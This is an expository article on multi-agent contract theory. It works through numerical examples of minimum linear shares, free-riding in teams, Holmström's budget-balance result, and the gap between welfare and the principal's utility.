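# Welfare and the principal's utility as objectives in multi-agent contract design

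## A shared project, hidden effort and payment by shares

Multi-agent contract design is the study of how a principal, who owns a project and writes the contracts, should pay several agents for work on it when the principal can see how the project turned out but not who worked on it. Each agent may work on the project at a private cost. The subject is part of contract theory, the area of economics for which Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström received the Nobel prize in 2016, and Holmström's 1982 paper on teams remains its classic reference. Computer scientists took it up in the 2000s because choosing a team from a large pool of candidates is computationally hard, with far more possible teams than anyone could check one by one. Examples of principals include hospitals that coordinate physicians and technology firms that hire engineers for interdependent tasks (Feldman, *Combinatorial Contract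 Design*, 2025), and a brand that pays an AI agent by results to write its marketing (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, 2026).

A company designing payments for a team will usually want to keep as much of the project's value as it can. A government agency may care more about welfare, which is the project's value minus what the work costs the people who do it, regardless of who gets the money. Algorithmic work on teams pursued the company's goal almost exclusively until *Welfare and Beyond in Multi-Agent Contracts* (Aharoni, Hoefer and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) began a systematic study of welfare. Both goals use the same underlying model. *Combinatorial agency* (Babaioff, Feldman and colleagues, 2012) introduced an early version, in which the principal observes only the outcome of the whole team, and *Multi-Agent Contracts* (Dütting,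 Ezra and colleagues, 2022) gave it the more general form that later work uses.

### A team of two

Suppose a hospital needs labels for a large set of medical scans and can hire two annotators, Ada and Ben. The dataset is worth 100 to the hospital (in thousands of dollars) if the labels are usable and nothing otherwise. Each annotator either works carefully, which costs 5 in time and trouble, or shirks, which costs nothing. Careful work by Ada raises the chance of a usable dataset by 50 percentage points, and careful work by Ben raises it by 25. If both shirk, the project fails. The hospital can test the finished dataset but cannot tell who worked carefully. Data annotation is a standard illustration in this literature, and the numbers come from an example in *Fair Team Contracts* (Chen, Castiglioni and Li, 2025), multiplied by a hundred.

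The project value f(S) is the project's expected value when exactly the agents in team S work. Here f is 50 if only Ada works, 25 if only Ben does, 75 if both do and 0 if neither does. These are averages, because the dataset is worth either 100 or 0. The model assumes that an extra worker never lowers f and that f is zero when nobody works. Otherwise, f can be almost any function, and most of the difficulty comes from this generality.

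An agent's marginal contribution to a team is the value lost if that agent stops working while the others continue. Ben's is 75 − 50 = 25 and Ada's is 75 − 25 = 50. In this project the contributions add up, so Ben adds 25 whether or not Ada works. Usually, though, an agent's marginal contribution depends on who else is working. If two annotators label many of the same scans, for example, either might bring the value to 50 alone, while both together bring it only to 75. Each then contributes 50 when working alone but only 25 when the other also works.

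The hospital uses a linear contract, which promises each agent a fixed share of the project's value. If Ben's share is 20 percent, he receives 20 when the dataset is usable and nothing when it is not, an average of 15 if both annotators work. The hospital cannot tell whether Ben worked, so he collects his share either way, but he bears the cost of 5 only if he works. His utility is share × f(S) − 5 if he works and share × f(S) if he shirks, where S is the team that actually worked. Without a share he has no reason to work, because he would bear the cost of his effort while the hospital received all the benefit. Economists call this problem moral hazard.

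### The minimum share

Ada's and Ben's pay each depend on what the other does, so a set of shares puts the agents in a game. The model assumes that they reach a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing only their own choice. Team S is an equilibrium if, given what the others do, everyone in it prefers to work and everyone outside it prefers to shirk. Later work proved that every set of shares in this model has at least one equilibrium in which nobody randomises, although many games have none.

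The smallest share that makes an agent i work follows directly. Agent i in team S works if

share × f(S) − cost ≥ share × f(S without i).

Moving the share terms to the left and the cost to the right gives

share × (f(S) − f(S without i)) ≥ cost,

and the expression in brackets is agent i's marginal contribution. So the minimum share is

share = cost ÷ marginal contribution.

Ada's minimum share is 5 ÷ 50, or 10 percent, and Ben's is 5 ÷ 25, or 20 percent. An agent outside the principal's chosen team gets a share of zero and shirks, because effort has a positive cost. This determines the payments for any given team, so the principal only has to choose the team.

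Ben adds half as much as Ada but receives twice the share. A share pays him if the project succeeds, whether or not he worked, so he weighs the cost of his effort against the difference his work makes to his expected pay. If he shirks while Ada works, the dataset still has an even chance of being usable, and he still collects his share if it is. With a 10 percent share, working would raise his expected pay by 10 percent of 25, or 2.5, but the effort costs him 5. The less an agent's work adds to the result, the more the agent can expect to collect without doing it, and the larger the share needed to make the work worthwhile. If the contribution is smaller than the cost, the minimum share is above 100 percent and no sensible principal would hire that agent for that team.

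Chen and colleagues use the example to argue that contracts built only from minimum shares can be unfair, since Ada contributes more than Ben but ends up with less. In their proposed test, two agents swap shares, everyone reconsiders whether to work, and the contract fails if either of the two would gain. Ada would gain here because she would keep working for Ben's 20 percent, and her utility would rise from 2.5 to 5 even though Ben would shirk on her 10 percent. When each agent adds less to a larger team, the best contract that passes the test pays each hired agent their minimum share or a common floor, whichever is larger. In this example the floor is about 13.3 percent, so Ada gets a small raise, Ben's share stays the same, and the hospital keeps 50 instead of 52.5. Most of the literature does not impose such a test.

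### Ties and the choice of equilibrium

With shares of exactly 10 and 20 percent, Ada and Ben are both indifferent between working and shirking. In this project, neither one's gain from working depends on what the other does, so every combination of working and shirking is an equilibrium, including the one where both shirk and the hospital gets nothing. By convention, researchers assume that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers, and that the principal may pick among the equilibria if a set of shares allows several. Feldman therefore treats a contract as the shares together with the equilibrium they are meant to produce.

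The convention is fairly harmless for ties. If the hospital offers 10.1 and 20.1 percent, both annotators strictly prefer to work, and the hospital gives up 0.2 percent of 75, or 0.15, an amount it can make as small as it likes. The exception is a principal whose budget leaves no room for any extra. *Budget-Feasible Contracts* (Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues, 2025) describes a project with one agent whose effort costs half of the project's value, and a principal who may pay out at most half. Only a share of exactly one half can get the agent to work, and at that share shirking is also an equilibrium. So every contract within this principal's budget has an equilibrium that leaves her with nothing.

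The other half of the convention, that the principal can choose among equilibria, is a stronger assumption. Agents may settle on a bad equilibrium, and a small raise may not move them out of it. How much this matters depends on the type of project. *Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2025) covers the case where f is submodular, meaning that an agent adds less the larger the team. It shows that the principal can replace any contract that has one good equilibrium with a modified contract in which every equilibrium gives her at least a fixed fraction of what she would have had in the good one. That fraction does not shrink as the number of agents grows. The result also covers agents who randomise or coordinate their choices, as agents who learn by trial and error may end up doing. For a somewhat wider class of projects called XOS,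 no such guarantee is possible, so the assumption that the principal can choose the equilibrium matters there.

The same paper also considers equilibria in which agents randomise or coordinate their effort, whereas the main theory covers only those in which nobody randomises. The principal can sometimes do strictly better with random or coordinated effort, even when f is submodular, but for both submodular and XOS projects she gains at most a constant factor. Giving up that gain seems reasonable because it makes the theory much simpler.

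### Why pay only on success, and only by shares

The hospital could add a payment for an unusable dataset to the shares, but this would only cost it more. Suppose it pays Ben an amount a on success and b on failure. His work makes success 25 percentage points more likely, so it raises his expected pay by 0.25 × (a − b). He works only if this is at least 5, so a must exceed b by at least 20. With b = 0 the hospital can offer a = 20, but with b = 5 it must offer a = 25, and Ben receives 5 more whatever happens without any stronger reason to work. In *Multi-Agent Contracts*, Dütting and colleagues prove this in general for projects that either succeed or fail: if any contract can get a team to work, a linear one can, and the cheapest contract for that team is the linear contract with the minimum shares. The only teams that no contract can motivate are those with an agent whose effort has a cost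 but makes no difference to the result.

The argument stops at b = 0 because of limited liability, which *Algorithmic Contract Theory* (Duetting, Talgam-Cohen and Feldman, 2024) defines as the requirement that payments go only from the principal to the agents. Without it, the hospital could pay Ben 10 if the dataset is usable and fine him 10 if it is not. The gap between the two payments is still 20, so he still works, but his expected pay falls to 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5, which just covers his cost. Ada would work for 7.5 on success and a fine of 2.5 on failure, which also averages 5. The hospital would then spend 10 in total and keep 65, compared with 52.5 under minimum shares. Few annotators would sign such a contract or could pay the fine, and limited liability excludes it. The rule therefore lets agents earn more than their effort costs them.

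With more than two possible outcomes, linear contracts can leave the principal worse off than the best contract would, even with one agent. In an example from the 2026 introduction by Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, a project can end up worth 0, 1 or 7. An agent who does nothing always produces 0. Moderate effort costs 1 and produces 1 or 7 with equal chance, an average of 4. High effort costs 2 and produces 7 five times out of six and 1 otherwise, an average of 6. The best linear contract leaves the principal with 3. To get high effort, she has to give the agent half of the project's value, because high effort adds 2 to the average and costs the agent 1 more than moderate effort does. But she could pay 3 if the project ends up worth 7, and nothing otherwise. The agent is then indifferent between moderate and high effort, and by convention the tie is resolved in her favour, so he chooses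 high effort. The expected payment is 2.5 and she keeps 3.5. She saves by paying nothing when the project is worth 1, a result that a linear contract rewards even though it is mild evidence of slacking, being three times as likely under moderate effort as under high effort.

Shares still have advantages in such cases. To work out the contract that pays only for a 7, the principal must know the exact probability of every outcome under every level of effort. If she knows only the average value that each team would produce, no contract guarantees her more in the worst case than the best linear one, as Dütting and colleagues prove for teams in an appendix to *Multi-Agent Contracts*. The minimum-share formula also still holds with many outcomes, because a linear contract's expected payment depends only on f(S). The theory of shares therefore extends to projects with many outcomes, but there it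 finds the best linear contract, which may not be the best contract overall.

### Feasible teams

A team is feasible if its minimum shares add up to at most 1, so that the project's value can cover the payments. Ada and Ben need 30 percent between them, so they are feasible. The overlapping annotators from earlier are not feasible if effort costs each of them 25. Either one alone brings the value to 50, and together they bring it to 75. *Multi-Agent Contracts* uses these numbers in an example, again multiplied here by a hundred. When both work, each adds 25 at a cost of 25, so each needs a share of 100 percent, and the hospital would owe 200 on a dataset worth 100. It does best to hire one of them for a share of 50 percent and keep 25.

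A principal who maximises her own utility needs no separate feasibility constraint, because an infeasible team leaves her with a loss on average and she can always get zero by hiring nobody. Welfare ignores who pays whom, so a planner who maximises it might choose an infeasible team unless feasibility is written into the problem as a constraint.

### Three things to maximise

The contract designer might naturally want to maximize any of three quantities, each of which depends on the team S. The first is the project value f(S), which a public institution might care about if it wants as much output as possible. The second is welfare, f(S) − c(S), where c(S) is the team's total cost of effort. The third is the principal's utility, (1 − total shares) × f(S), which is the value she keeps after paying the shares. Some papers call it profit or revenue. The values for the hospital are as follows.

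| Who works | Total share | Project value | Welfare | Principal's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 20% | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| Ada | 10% | 50 | 45 | 45 |
| Ada and Ben | 30% | 75 | 65 | 52.5 |

Welfare equals the principal's utility plus the utilities of all the agents. Payments cancel in this sum because they only move money from the principal to the agents. When both annotators work, the hospital keeps 52.5, Ada nets 7.5 − 5 = 2.5 and Ben nets 15 − 5 = 10, so welfare is 65. The shares affect welfare only by changing who works.

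In every row the principal's utility is at most the welfare, and the welfare is at most the project value. This holds for every feasible team. Welfare cannot exceed the project value because effort never has a negative cost. The principal's utility cannot exceed welfare because no agent ends up with less than zero: an agent could always shirk and collect a share of whatever the others produce, which is never negative, so an agent who chooses to work must do at least as well as that. Feasibility adds a floor, since shares of at most 1 mean that the principal does not lose money on average. The complete ordering is

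0 ≤ principal's utility ≤ welfare ≤ project value.

All three quantities are largest here when both annotators work, though in other projects they can be largest for different teams. In this project, adding Ben to a team that already has Ada raises welfare by 20 but the hospital's own utility by only 7.5.

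## With one agent, maximising welfare is easy

If a project has only one agent, a planner can maximise welfare by giving that agent a share of 1, the project's whole value. The agent's utility is then the project's value minus the cost of his effort. This is also the project's welfare, so the action that maximises his utility also maximises welfare.

This works however many actions the agent has. Suppose each action has an expected value R and a cost c. With a share α, the agent's utility is α × R − c. With a share of 1, it is R − c, which equals welfare, so he picks the action that maximises welfare. The planner does not need to know any of the values or costs, because the agent compares the actions himself. The same contract works even if the agent can take on any combination of twenty tasks, and so has over a million possible actions, although the model then assumes that he can find his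 best combination.

The principal keeps nothing under this contract, so she would not offer it herself. It also works with only one agent, since two agents cannot both receive the whole value.

### Three levels of effort

The project that can end up worth 0, 1 or 7, from the 2026 introduction by Dütting and colleagues, shows how welfare and the principal's utility change as the share rises. Moderate effort costs the agent 1 and produces 4 on average, and high effort costs 2 and produces 6, so the highest possible welfare is 6 − 2 = 4.

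With a share α, the agent gets 4α − 1 from moderate effort and 6α − 2 from high effort. The first is zero at α = 1/4, and the two are equal at α = 1/2, so he switches actions at those two shares.

| Share | Agent's choice | Project value | Agent's utility | Principal's utility | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/4 | Moderate effort | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1/2 | High effort | 6 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
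| 3/4 | High effort | 6 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 1 | High effort | 6 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Between the switching points, a higher share costs the principal money and changes nothing else. Her utility falls from 3 towards 2 as the share rises from 1/4 to 1/2, jumps back to 3 when the agent switches to high effort, and then falls to 0. So she can find her best linear contract by comparing only the shares at which the agent switches, and here both give her a utility of 3.

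A share of 1/2 yields the maximum welfare of 4, so a share of 1 is sufficient but not necessary. In general, welfare never falls as the share rises. The agent switches to a more valuable action only if his share of the extra value covers the extra cost, so the full extra value also covers it and the switch cannot lower welfare. A planner who wanted to leave the principal as much as possible could choose the lowest share that maximises welfare, but would need to know the values and costs to find it.

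The principal has no reason to induce high effort unless she keeps more by doing so. In this project she is indifferent between moderate and high effort. But if high effort cost 2.1 instead of 2, the agent would need a share of 0.55 to choose it, and the principal would keep only 2.7. She would therefore offer 1/4 for moderate effort and keep 3, so welfare would be 3 rather than the 3.9 that high effort would give.

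She could avoid that loss with a contract that pays only for a 7, but the two goals can also conflict on a project that either succeeds or fails, where no contract does better than a linear one. In an example from Feldman, an agent can do any combination of three tasks, which raise the chance of success by 30, 20 and 50 percentage points. Success is worth 100, and the tasks cost him 10, 10 and 40. He does each task once his share of the value it adds covers its cost, which happens at shares of 1/3, 1/2 and 4/5. The principal keeps 20, 25 and 20 at those shares, so she chooses 1/2. The agent then skips the third task, which would have added 50 to the project's expected value at a cost of 40, so welfare is 30 instead of 40.

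She doesn't raise the agent's share to 4/5 to get the third task done, because that share would also apply to the two tasks he already does for less. *Bounds on the welfare loss from moral hazard with limited liability* (Balmaceda, Balseiro and colleagues, 2016) compares the principal to a monopsonist, a buyer without competitors, who buys too little because a higher price would apply to everything she buys.

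### Selling the project

Even the best contract of any form for the project worth 0, 1 or 7 leaves the principal with 3.5, short of the 4 that the project can generate. She could get all 4 by selling the project to the agent for 4 upfront and letting him keep whatever it turns out to be worth. He has already paid the fee when he chooses his effort, so it does not affect his choice, and he picks high effort, as he does whenever his share is 1. On average he receives 6, pays 4 and bears a cost of 2, which leaves him with zero. If she charges slightly less than 4, he strictly prefers to accept.

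Selling to the agent produces the highest welfare, and the fee moves that welfare to the principal. More generally, *The cost of moral hazard and limited liability in the principal-agent problem* (Balmaceda, Balseiro and colleagues, 2010) proves that if fines and fees are possible, the principal can get the agent to choose any action that some contract can motivate, for an expected payment equal to the action's cost. Her utility then equals welfare, so maximising one maximises the other.

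Limited liability rules out selling the project to the agent. One time in six, high effort produces a project worth only 1, so the agent, who paid 4 for it, loses 3 before counting his effort. In *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2018) also call the solution unsatisfying in practice, since salespeople do not usually buy the company they work for.

Some businesses come close to this. *Cost of Providing Incentives*, a chapter of an open textbook, describes the estate agency RE/MAX, which pays its agents close to 100 percent of commissions and charges them a fixed monthly fee, while agents at most agencies receive about 50 percent on average. An agent with savings and steady sales can afford a monthly fee much more easily than an annotator could buy a dataset.

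Selling the project, even to a rich agent, doesn't produce the best outcome if the agent dislikes risk more than the principal does, because the sale puts all the risk on the agent. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Christopher Adams finds a similar problem when the agent cares less than the principal about the future, since such an agent will favour quick returns even as the owner. The models in this literature avoid both problems by assuming that everyone is indifferent to risk and that the project happens once, so limited liability is the only reason that maximising the principal's utility can conflict with maximising welfare.

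### How large the difference can be

Balmaceda and colleagues measure the welfare loss by dividing the highest possible welfare by the welfare under the contract that is best for the principal. They find that in the worst case this ratio equals the number of effort levels available to the agent. With ten levels, for example, the principal's choice can cut welfare to a tenth of its maximum. The result assumes, among other things, that better outcomes are stronger evidence of higher effort and that welfare has a single peak as effort rises. Under somewhat different assumptions, it also holds when the principal can use only linear contracts.

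Dütting and colleagues gave a short argument for linear contracts in their 2018 paper. Consider the exact share at which the agent switches from one action to the next. He is indifferent there, so the switch does not change his utility, and the entire increase in welfare goes to the principal. What she keeps after the switch is therefore at least as large as that increase. The highest welfare is the welfare of the action the agent takes for free plus all the increases that follow. With n actions, it is a sum of at most n amounts, and none of them exceeds what she can keep with some linear contract. So

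highest welfare ≤ n × best principal's utility.

In the example with three levels of effort, welfare rises by 3 when the agent's share reaches 1/4 and by another 1 when it reaches 1/2, and the principal can keep 3 at either share. This inequality bounds the welfare–utility gap, which is the ratio of the best welfare to the best principal's utility. This is stronger than a bound on lost welfare, because welfare under the principal's preferred contract is at least her utility.

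The loss can be small even when the agent has many actions to choose from. If the most valuable action is worth H times as much as the least valuable, the 2018 paper shows that the loss grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of H, however many actions there are. The same bound holds if H is instead the ratio of the highest cost to the lowest. Balmaceda and colleagues have a similar result for the chance of the best outcome. If the highest effort makes that outcome r times as likely as the lowest effort, then under their assumptions the loss is at most a factor of 1 + ln(r), which is about 3.3 when r = 10. When the agent's job consists of many identical and independent tasks, with high or low effort on each, the loss stays below a factor of 2 regardless of the number of tasks. This is because the principal's best contract gets the agent to work hard on either all of them or none.

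The loss also shrinks if the project is worth something even in the worst outcome. In the 2010 paper, Balmaceda and colleagues calculate how much it shrinks from the amount by which the worst outcome exceeds the lowest wage the principal may pay. With five effort levels, the general bound is 5, but it falls to 1.8 if this excess is as large as the difference in welfare between the highest and lowest effort.

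### A project where every share earns the same

The general bound is still tight, and *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* proves this by constructing a project that reaches it. Each action is worth many times as much as the one before, but costs so much more that welfare rises by only about 1. The version below has four actions, each worth ten times as much as the one before.

| Action | Project value | Cost | Welfare | Smallest share needed | Principal's utility |
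|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 90% | 1 |
| 3 | 100 | 97.2 | 2.8 | 99% | 1 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 996.3 | 3.7 | 99.9% | 1 |

The smallest share that moves the agent up to the next action is the extra cost divided by the extra value, so moving the agent from action 2 to action 3 takes 89.1 ÷ 90, or 99 percent. The principal keeps 1 whichever action she aims for, since 10 percent of 10, 1 percent of 100 and 0.1 percent of 1,000 are all 1. The agent gets the rest of the welfare. If each action is worth a hundred times as much as the last instead of ten times, the fourth action's welfare rises to 3.97, and larger multiples bring it as close to 4 as desired. With n actions, the gap approaches n in the same way.

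The benefit of a more complicated contract depends on how much the principal can learn about the agent's action from the outcome. In the 2018 paper each action always produces its own value, so an outcome of 1,000 proves that the agent took action 4. The principal can pay 996.3 for that outcome and nothing for any other, and keep the remaining 3.7. The same table could also describe a project that is worth 1,000 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, where the four actions have a 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 percent chance of success. Linear contracts are then as good as any, so no contract earns her more than 1.

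The worst case in the 2010 paper by Balmaceda and colleagues is a project of this kind with five effort levels. They set the costs so that the principal strictly prefers the lowest effort, which gives a welfare of about 1 when about 5 is possible.

These projects are extreme. The agent in the table spends 996.3 to produce 1,000, and an owner would have little reason to pursue such a thin margin. Dütting and colleagues point out that linear contracts do badly only if the agent has many actions and both values and costs are spread over a huge range, and that few if any popular versions of the model have all these features.

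The worst case also depends on what the model assumes about the agent. It gets worse when the principal does not know which of T types the agent is, and *Contracts under Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection* (2020) shows that the best linear contract can then fall short of the highest welfare by a factor that grows like n × log T. *The Complexity of Contracts* (2020) proves that if the agent is willing to take an action that is only close to his best, a linear contract can give the principal a constant fraction of the highest welfare, however many actions there are. The worst cases therefore seem to depend on an agent who responds to tiny differences in pay.

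### One agent who works or shirks

An agent who can only work or shirk has two actions, so by the general bound the highest welfare is at most twice the principal's highest utility. How close the ratio gets to two depends on what the project is worth if the agent shirks.

In another example from the 2018 paper, low effort costs nothing and produces 1, while high effort costs 4/3 and produces 3. The agent needs a share of 4/3 ÷ (3 − 1), or 2/3, to choose high effort. High effort gives the highest welfare, 5/3, but the principal then keeps 1, the same as she would keep by paying nothing. The agent's expected pay for high effort is 2, which exceeds his cost by 2/3. This surplus, which economists call a rent, equals his share of the 1 that the project would have produced with low effort.

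If shirking produces nothing, the agent earns no rent. His minimum share is his cost divided by the project's value, so his expected pay equals his cost, and the principal keeps the value minus the cost, which is the entire welfare. For example, the hospital that hires only Ada keeps the full welfare of 45. A principal who maximises her own utility therefore makes the same choice as a planner who maximises welfare, and the gap is 1.

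In the standard model of teams, a project is worth nothing when nobody works, so this is true of every team of one. Aharoni and colleagues rely on it to bound the gap for larger teams. But once Ben joins Ada, each earns a rent.

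## Why free-riding makes welfare hard to maximise with several agents

A share of 1 maximises welfare with one agent, but a planner cannot give a share of 1 to each of several agents. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmström, 1982) first considers a partnership with no principal, in which each partner can choose any level of effort and their efforts together determine the output exactly. The partners can see the output but not one another's effort, so their agreement can only specify how they will divide each possible amount of output. The agreement is budget-balancing if it always divides the whole output among them. Holmström proved that under any budget-balancing agreement, the partners never all choose the efficient effort, meaning the effort that maximises welfare.

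### Why the shares are too small

Welfare is highest when each partner works up to the point where a little more effort would cost exactly as much as it adds to output:

marginal value = marginal cost.

A partner deciding for himself counts only the part of the extra output that he will receive. If that part is his marginal share, he works up to the point where

marginal share × marginal value = marginal cost.

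Both equations can hold only if his marginal share is 1, so that his pay rises by a dollar for every extra dollar of output. The same is true of every other partner, so the marginal shares of ten partners would need to add up to 10. But they add up to 1, because the partners have only one more dollar to divide when output rises by a dollar.

In *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of notes on Holmström's paper, Border (2004) calls this argument a "fake proof" because it assumes that pay changes smoothly with output. The partners might prefer an agreement under which pay jumps, such as one with a bonus for reaching a target, and a marginal share is undefined at a jump.

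The full proof also covers sharing rules that jump. Suppose output on a large project falls a dollar short of its efficient level. Nobody can tell who slacked, so the agreement must cut each partner's pay by enough to deter him from causing the shortfall. Near the efficient level, a partner who lets output fall by a dollar saves about a dollar's worth of effort. Each partner must therefore lose about a dollar, so ten partners must lose about ten dollars in total. But they share all of the output, which fell by only one dollar, so together they can lose only one dollar. A jump can make one partner's loss large enough to deter him, but the money then goes to another partner, who gains from the shortfall.

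### Ten partners with equal shares

Suppose a partner who exerts effort e adds e to the output at a personal cost of e²/2. The marginal output of effort is 1 and its marginal cost is e, so the efficient effort is 1. Each partner then produces 1 at a cost of 0.5, so ten partners create a welfare of 5.

If the ten partners split the output equally, each keeps a tenth of whatever he adds, so he chooses an effort of 0.1. Together they produce 1 at a total cost of 0.05, so welfare is 0.95. Each partner gets 0.095, compared with 0.5 if everyone worked efficiently. With n partners, each supplies 1/n of the efficient effort.

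| Partners | Effort of each | Total output | Welfare | Highest possible welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.95 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.995 | 50 |

A hundred partners together produce no more than one person working for himself. Welfare still rises a little with team size, because the same total effort is less burdensome when more people share it, but the highest possible welfare rises much faster.

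Unequal shares would do worse here because they would concentrate the same total effort on fewer people. More complicated agreements don't help either, since Iwata finds in *Team production and constant share* that constant shares can match their performance if a team divides its whole output. So 0.95 is the most these partners can reach if all ten work.

### Ten agents who work or shirk

The same problem appears in the standard model of teams, even though that model has a principal and its agents can only work or shirk. Suppose each of ten agents adds 10 to a project's value at a cost of 9, regardless of who else works. Each working agent raises welfare by 1, so the unconstrained welfare, which is the highest welfare of any team whether or not the project can pay for it, is 10.

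The minimum share is 9 ÷ 10, or 0.9. Two agents would need 1.8 between them, so the planner can hire only one, and the highest feasible welfare is 1. If she instead promised each of the ten agents a tenth of the value, working would cost each of them 9 and bring him only 1 more, so nobody would work.

The example is a special case of one from Aharoni and colleagues, in which each of n agents adds n at a cost of n − 1. Each agent needs a share of at least (n − 1)/n to work, so the contract can motivate only one agent, and unconstrained welfare is n times feasible welfare. With a hundred agents, free-riding eliminates 99 percent of the unconstrained welfare.

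The ratio cannot exceed n unless the agents are complements, meaning they produce more together than the sum of what they would produce separately. Aharoni and colleagues show this by comparing the best team with the best single agent. If the agents are not complements, the welfare of the best team is at most the sum of what its members would each create by working alone, which is at most n times the welfare of the best single agent. The planner can always hire that agent, because the model assumes that any agent working alone produces at least his cost.

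The principal keeps the entire welfare when she hires one agent, so the same argument shows that unconstrained welfare is at most n times her best utility. This limits how far the two goals can diverge when free-riding is severe. If free-riding makes the best feasible welfare M times smaller than the unconstrained welfare, then the best feasible welfare is at most n/M times her best utility. In the example with ten agents, free-riding accounts for the whole factor of 10, and the planner and the principal would both hire one agent.

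When agents' work is complementary, free-riding can lose almost all of the possible welfare, even with only two agents. Suppose that work costs each agent 10, that either alone produces 10.1, and that together they produce 28. When one agent works, the other adds 17.9 by working too, and needs about 56 percent of the output to be willing to do so. The two shares add up to more than 100 percent, so the planner cannot get both to work. The highest achievable welfare is 0.1, from one agent working, while both working would give 8, which is 80 times as much. If either alone produced 10.01, the ratio would be 800, and it grows without limit as that output approaches 10.

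But some complements remove the problem completely. If a project is worth 100 when all ten agents work and nothing otherwise, each agent's marginal contribution is 100. At a cost of 9, each needs a share of only 9 percent, so the ten need 90 percent between them and the planner achieves the full welfare of 10. An agent who shirks has nothing to free-ride on, because the others produce nothing without him. The total cost and total value are the same as in the example where only one agent could be hired, so the difference comes from how much of the value remains when one agent stops working.

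This makes the planner's problem much harder than it was with one agent. She now has to know what each agent adds to each possible team, work out which teams are feasible, and find the best of them. Economists have proposed several alternatives, each of which relaxes one of the assumptions behind Holmström's theorem.

### Paying everyone the full value

The most direct way to prevent free-riding is to give every agent a marginal share of 1 and fund the payments from another source. *Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) proposes such a rule for an organisation with separate units, whose head wants the unit managers to report truthfully and make good decisions. Each manager receives his own unit's payoff plus what the head expects all the other units to earn, minus a fixed charge. His pay therefore rises and falls with the expected payoff of the whole organisation, and the fixed charge doesn't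 affect his choices.

Groves did not require the payments to add up to any particular fraction of the output, and he suggested that they could be seen as "success indicators" instead of money. His managers also bear no cost of effort, so ordinary profit sharing gives them enough reason to make the right decision, however small their share. Free-riding becomes a problem only when the right decision is costly to the agent.

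If the ten agents who each add 10 at a cost of 9 all receive the project's full value, the principal owes 1,000 on a project worth 100. She could cover the missing 900 by collecting a deposit of 90 from each agent. When the other nine work, an agent nets 100 − 90 − 9 = 1 by working and 90 − 90 = 0 by shirking. All ten therefore work, and welfare is 10 without a subsidy.

But each agent has to deposit 90 to earn 1, and he loses 10 whenever a colleague shirks. Limited liability rules out such deposits for the same reason it rules out selling the project to a single agent. An outside funder who replaced the deposits would have to contribute 900 to create a welfare of 10, although a much smaller subsidy can still make somewhat larger teams feasible.

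The deposits also give their holder a reason to want an agent to shirk. If all ten agents work, she takes in 900 in deposits and 100 in output and pays out 1,000, so she breaks even. If one agent shirks, output falls to 90 and she pays out only 900, so she keeps 90.

### Group penalties

Holmström's own remedy needs no deposits, only an agreement that the team will not always divide the whole output. In Border's version, each partner receives a fixed payment if the output reaches its efficient level and nothing if it falls short. The payments only have to exceed each partner's cost of effort and add up to less than the output.

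The ten partners from the earlier example could agree that each receives 0.6 only if output reaches 10. A partner who slacks even slightly loses 0.6 and saves at most 0.5, so efficient effort is an equilibrium and welfare is 5. In total, the partners receive 6 of the output of 10, and 4 is left over.

Someone outside the team has to receive the output that the partners forfeit, as Rasmusen (1987) explains in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*. Otherwise, every partner would rather cancel the agreement after a shortfall and share the output than throw it away, so the partners would not believe their own threat. An outsider with a right to the forfeited output will object to any such change. Holmström saw this need for an outsider as a reason for a team to have a principal. Rasmusen describes her as working for the agents, who need her to hold them to their agreement.

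A lender could play the same part. The lecture notes *Moral hazard* suggest that the firm could borrow so much that it can pay both its debt and the bonuses only if everyone works efficiently. In the example, the firm would owe 4. If output fell below 10, it would default and the creditors would take everything.

The main weakness of such an agreement is that efficient effort is only one of its equilibria. If a partner expects another to shirk, he expects the team to miss its target and has no reason to work. Everyone shirking is also an equilibrium, because one partner alone could reach the target of 10 only at a cost of 50. According to the lecture notes, there is no easy solution unless the partners can observe one another's effort and the principal can base their pay on what they report to her.

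The principal also gains when the partners miss their target. When the ten partners reach it together, she keeps 4, but if one does nothing, the output is 9 and she keeps all of it. She could therefore offer one partner 1 to do nothing, which is better for him than the 0.1 he earns by working. She would keep 8, and the other nine would have worked for no pay.

Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, argue that the principal's incentive to cheat explains why firms use group penalties less than supervision, even though group penalties would save them the expense of supervising. Gaynor (1989), in *The presence of moral hazard in budget breaking*, gives the conditions under which the principal can cheat and designs a payment scheme for her that removes the incentive.

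Group penalties are also limited in the models that computer scientists study, because output there often reveals very little about effort. Suppose the ten agents work on a project that is worth 100 if it succeeds, and each of them raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points at a cost of 9. If one agent shirks, the project still succeeds nine times out of ten. Withholding all pay after a failure does not help, since a linear contract already does this. Each agent still needs a share of at least 0.9, so there is still only enough money to pay one of them.

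### Lotteries and deliberate shirking

Rasmusen showed that a team of risk-averse partners can do without an outsider. The team can punish a shortfall by replacing everyone's share with a lottery that decides which partners get the money, so none has to be thrown away.

Suppose one of ten partners does nothing, so the team produces 9 instead of 10. Under what Rasmusen calls a scapegoat contract, the team picks one member at random to receive nothing, and the other nine get 1 each. Under a "massacre" contract, one randomly chosen member receives all 9 and the others get nothing. Either way, each partner gets 0.9 on average, compared with a certain 1 if everyone works. A risk-neutral partner would still shirk, because he loses 0.1 on average and saves 0.5 in effort. But a sufficiently cautious partner would much rather have a certain 1 than a one-in-ten chance of 9.

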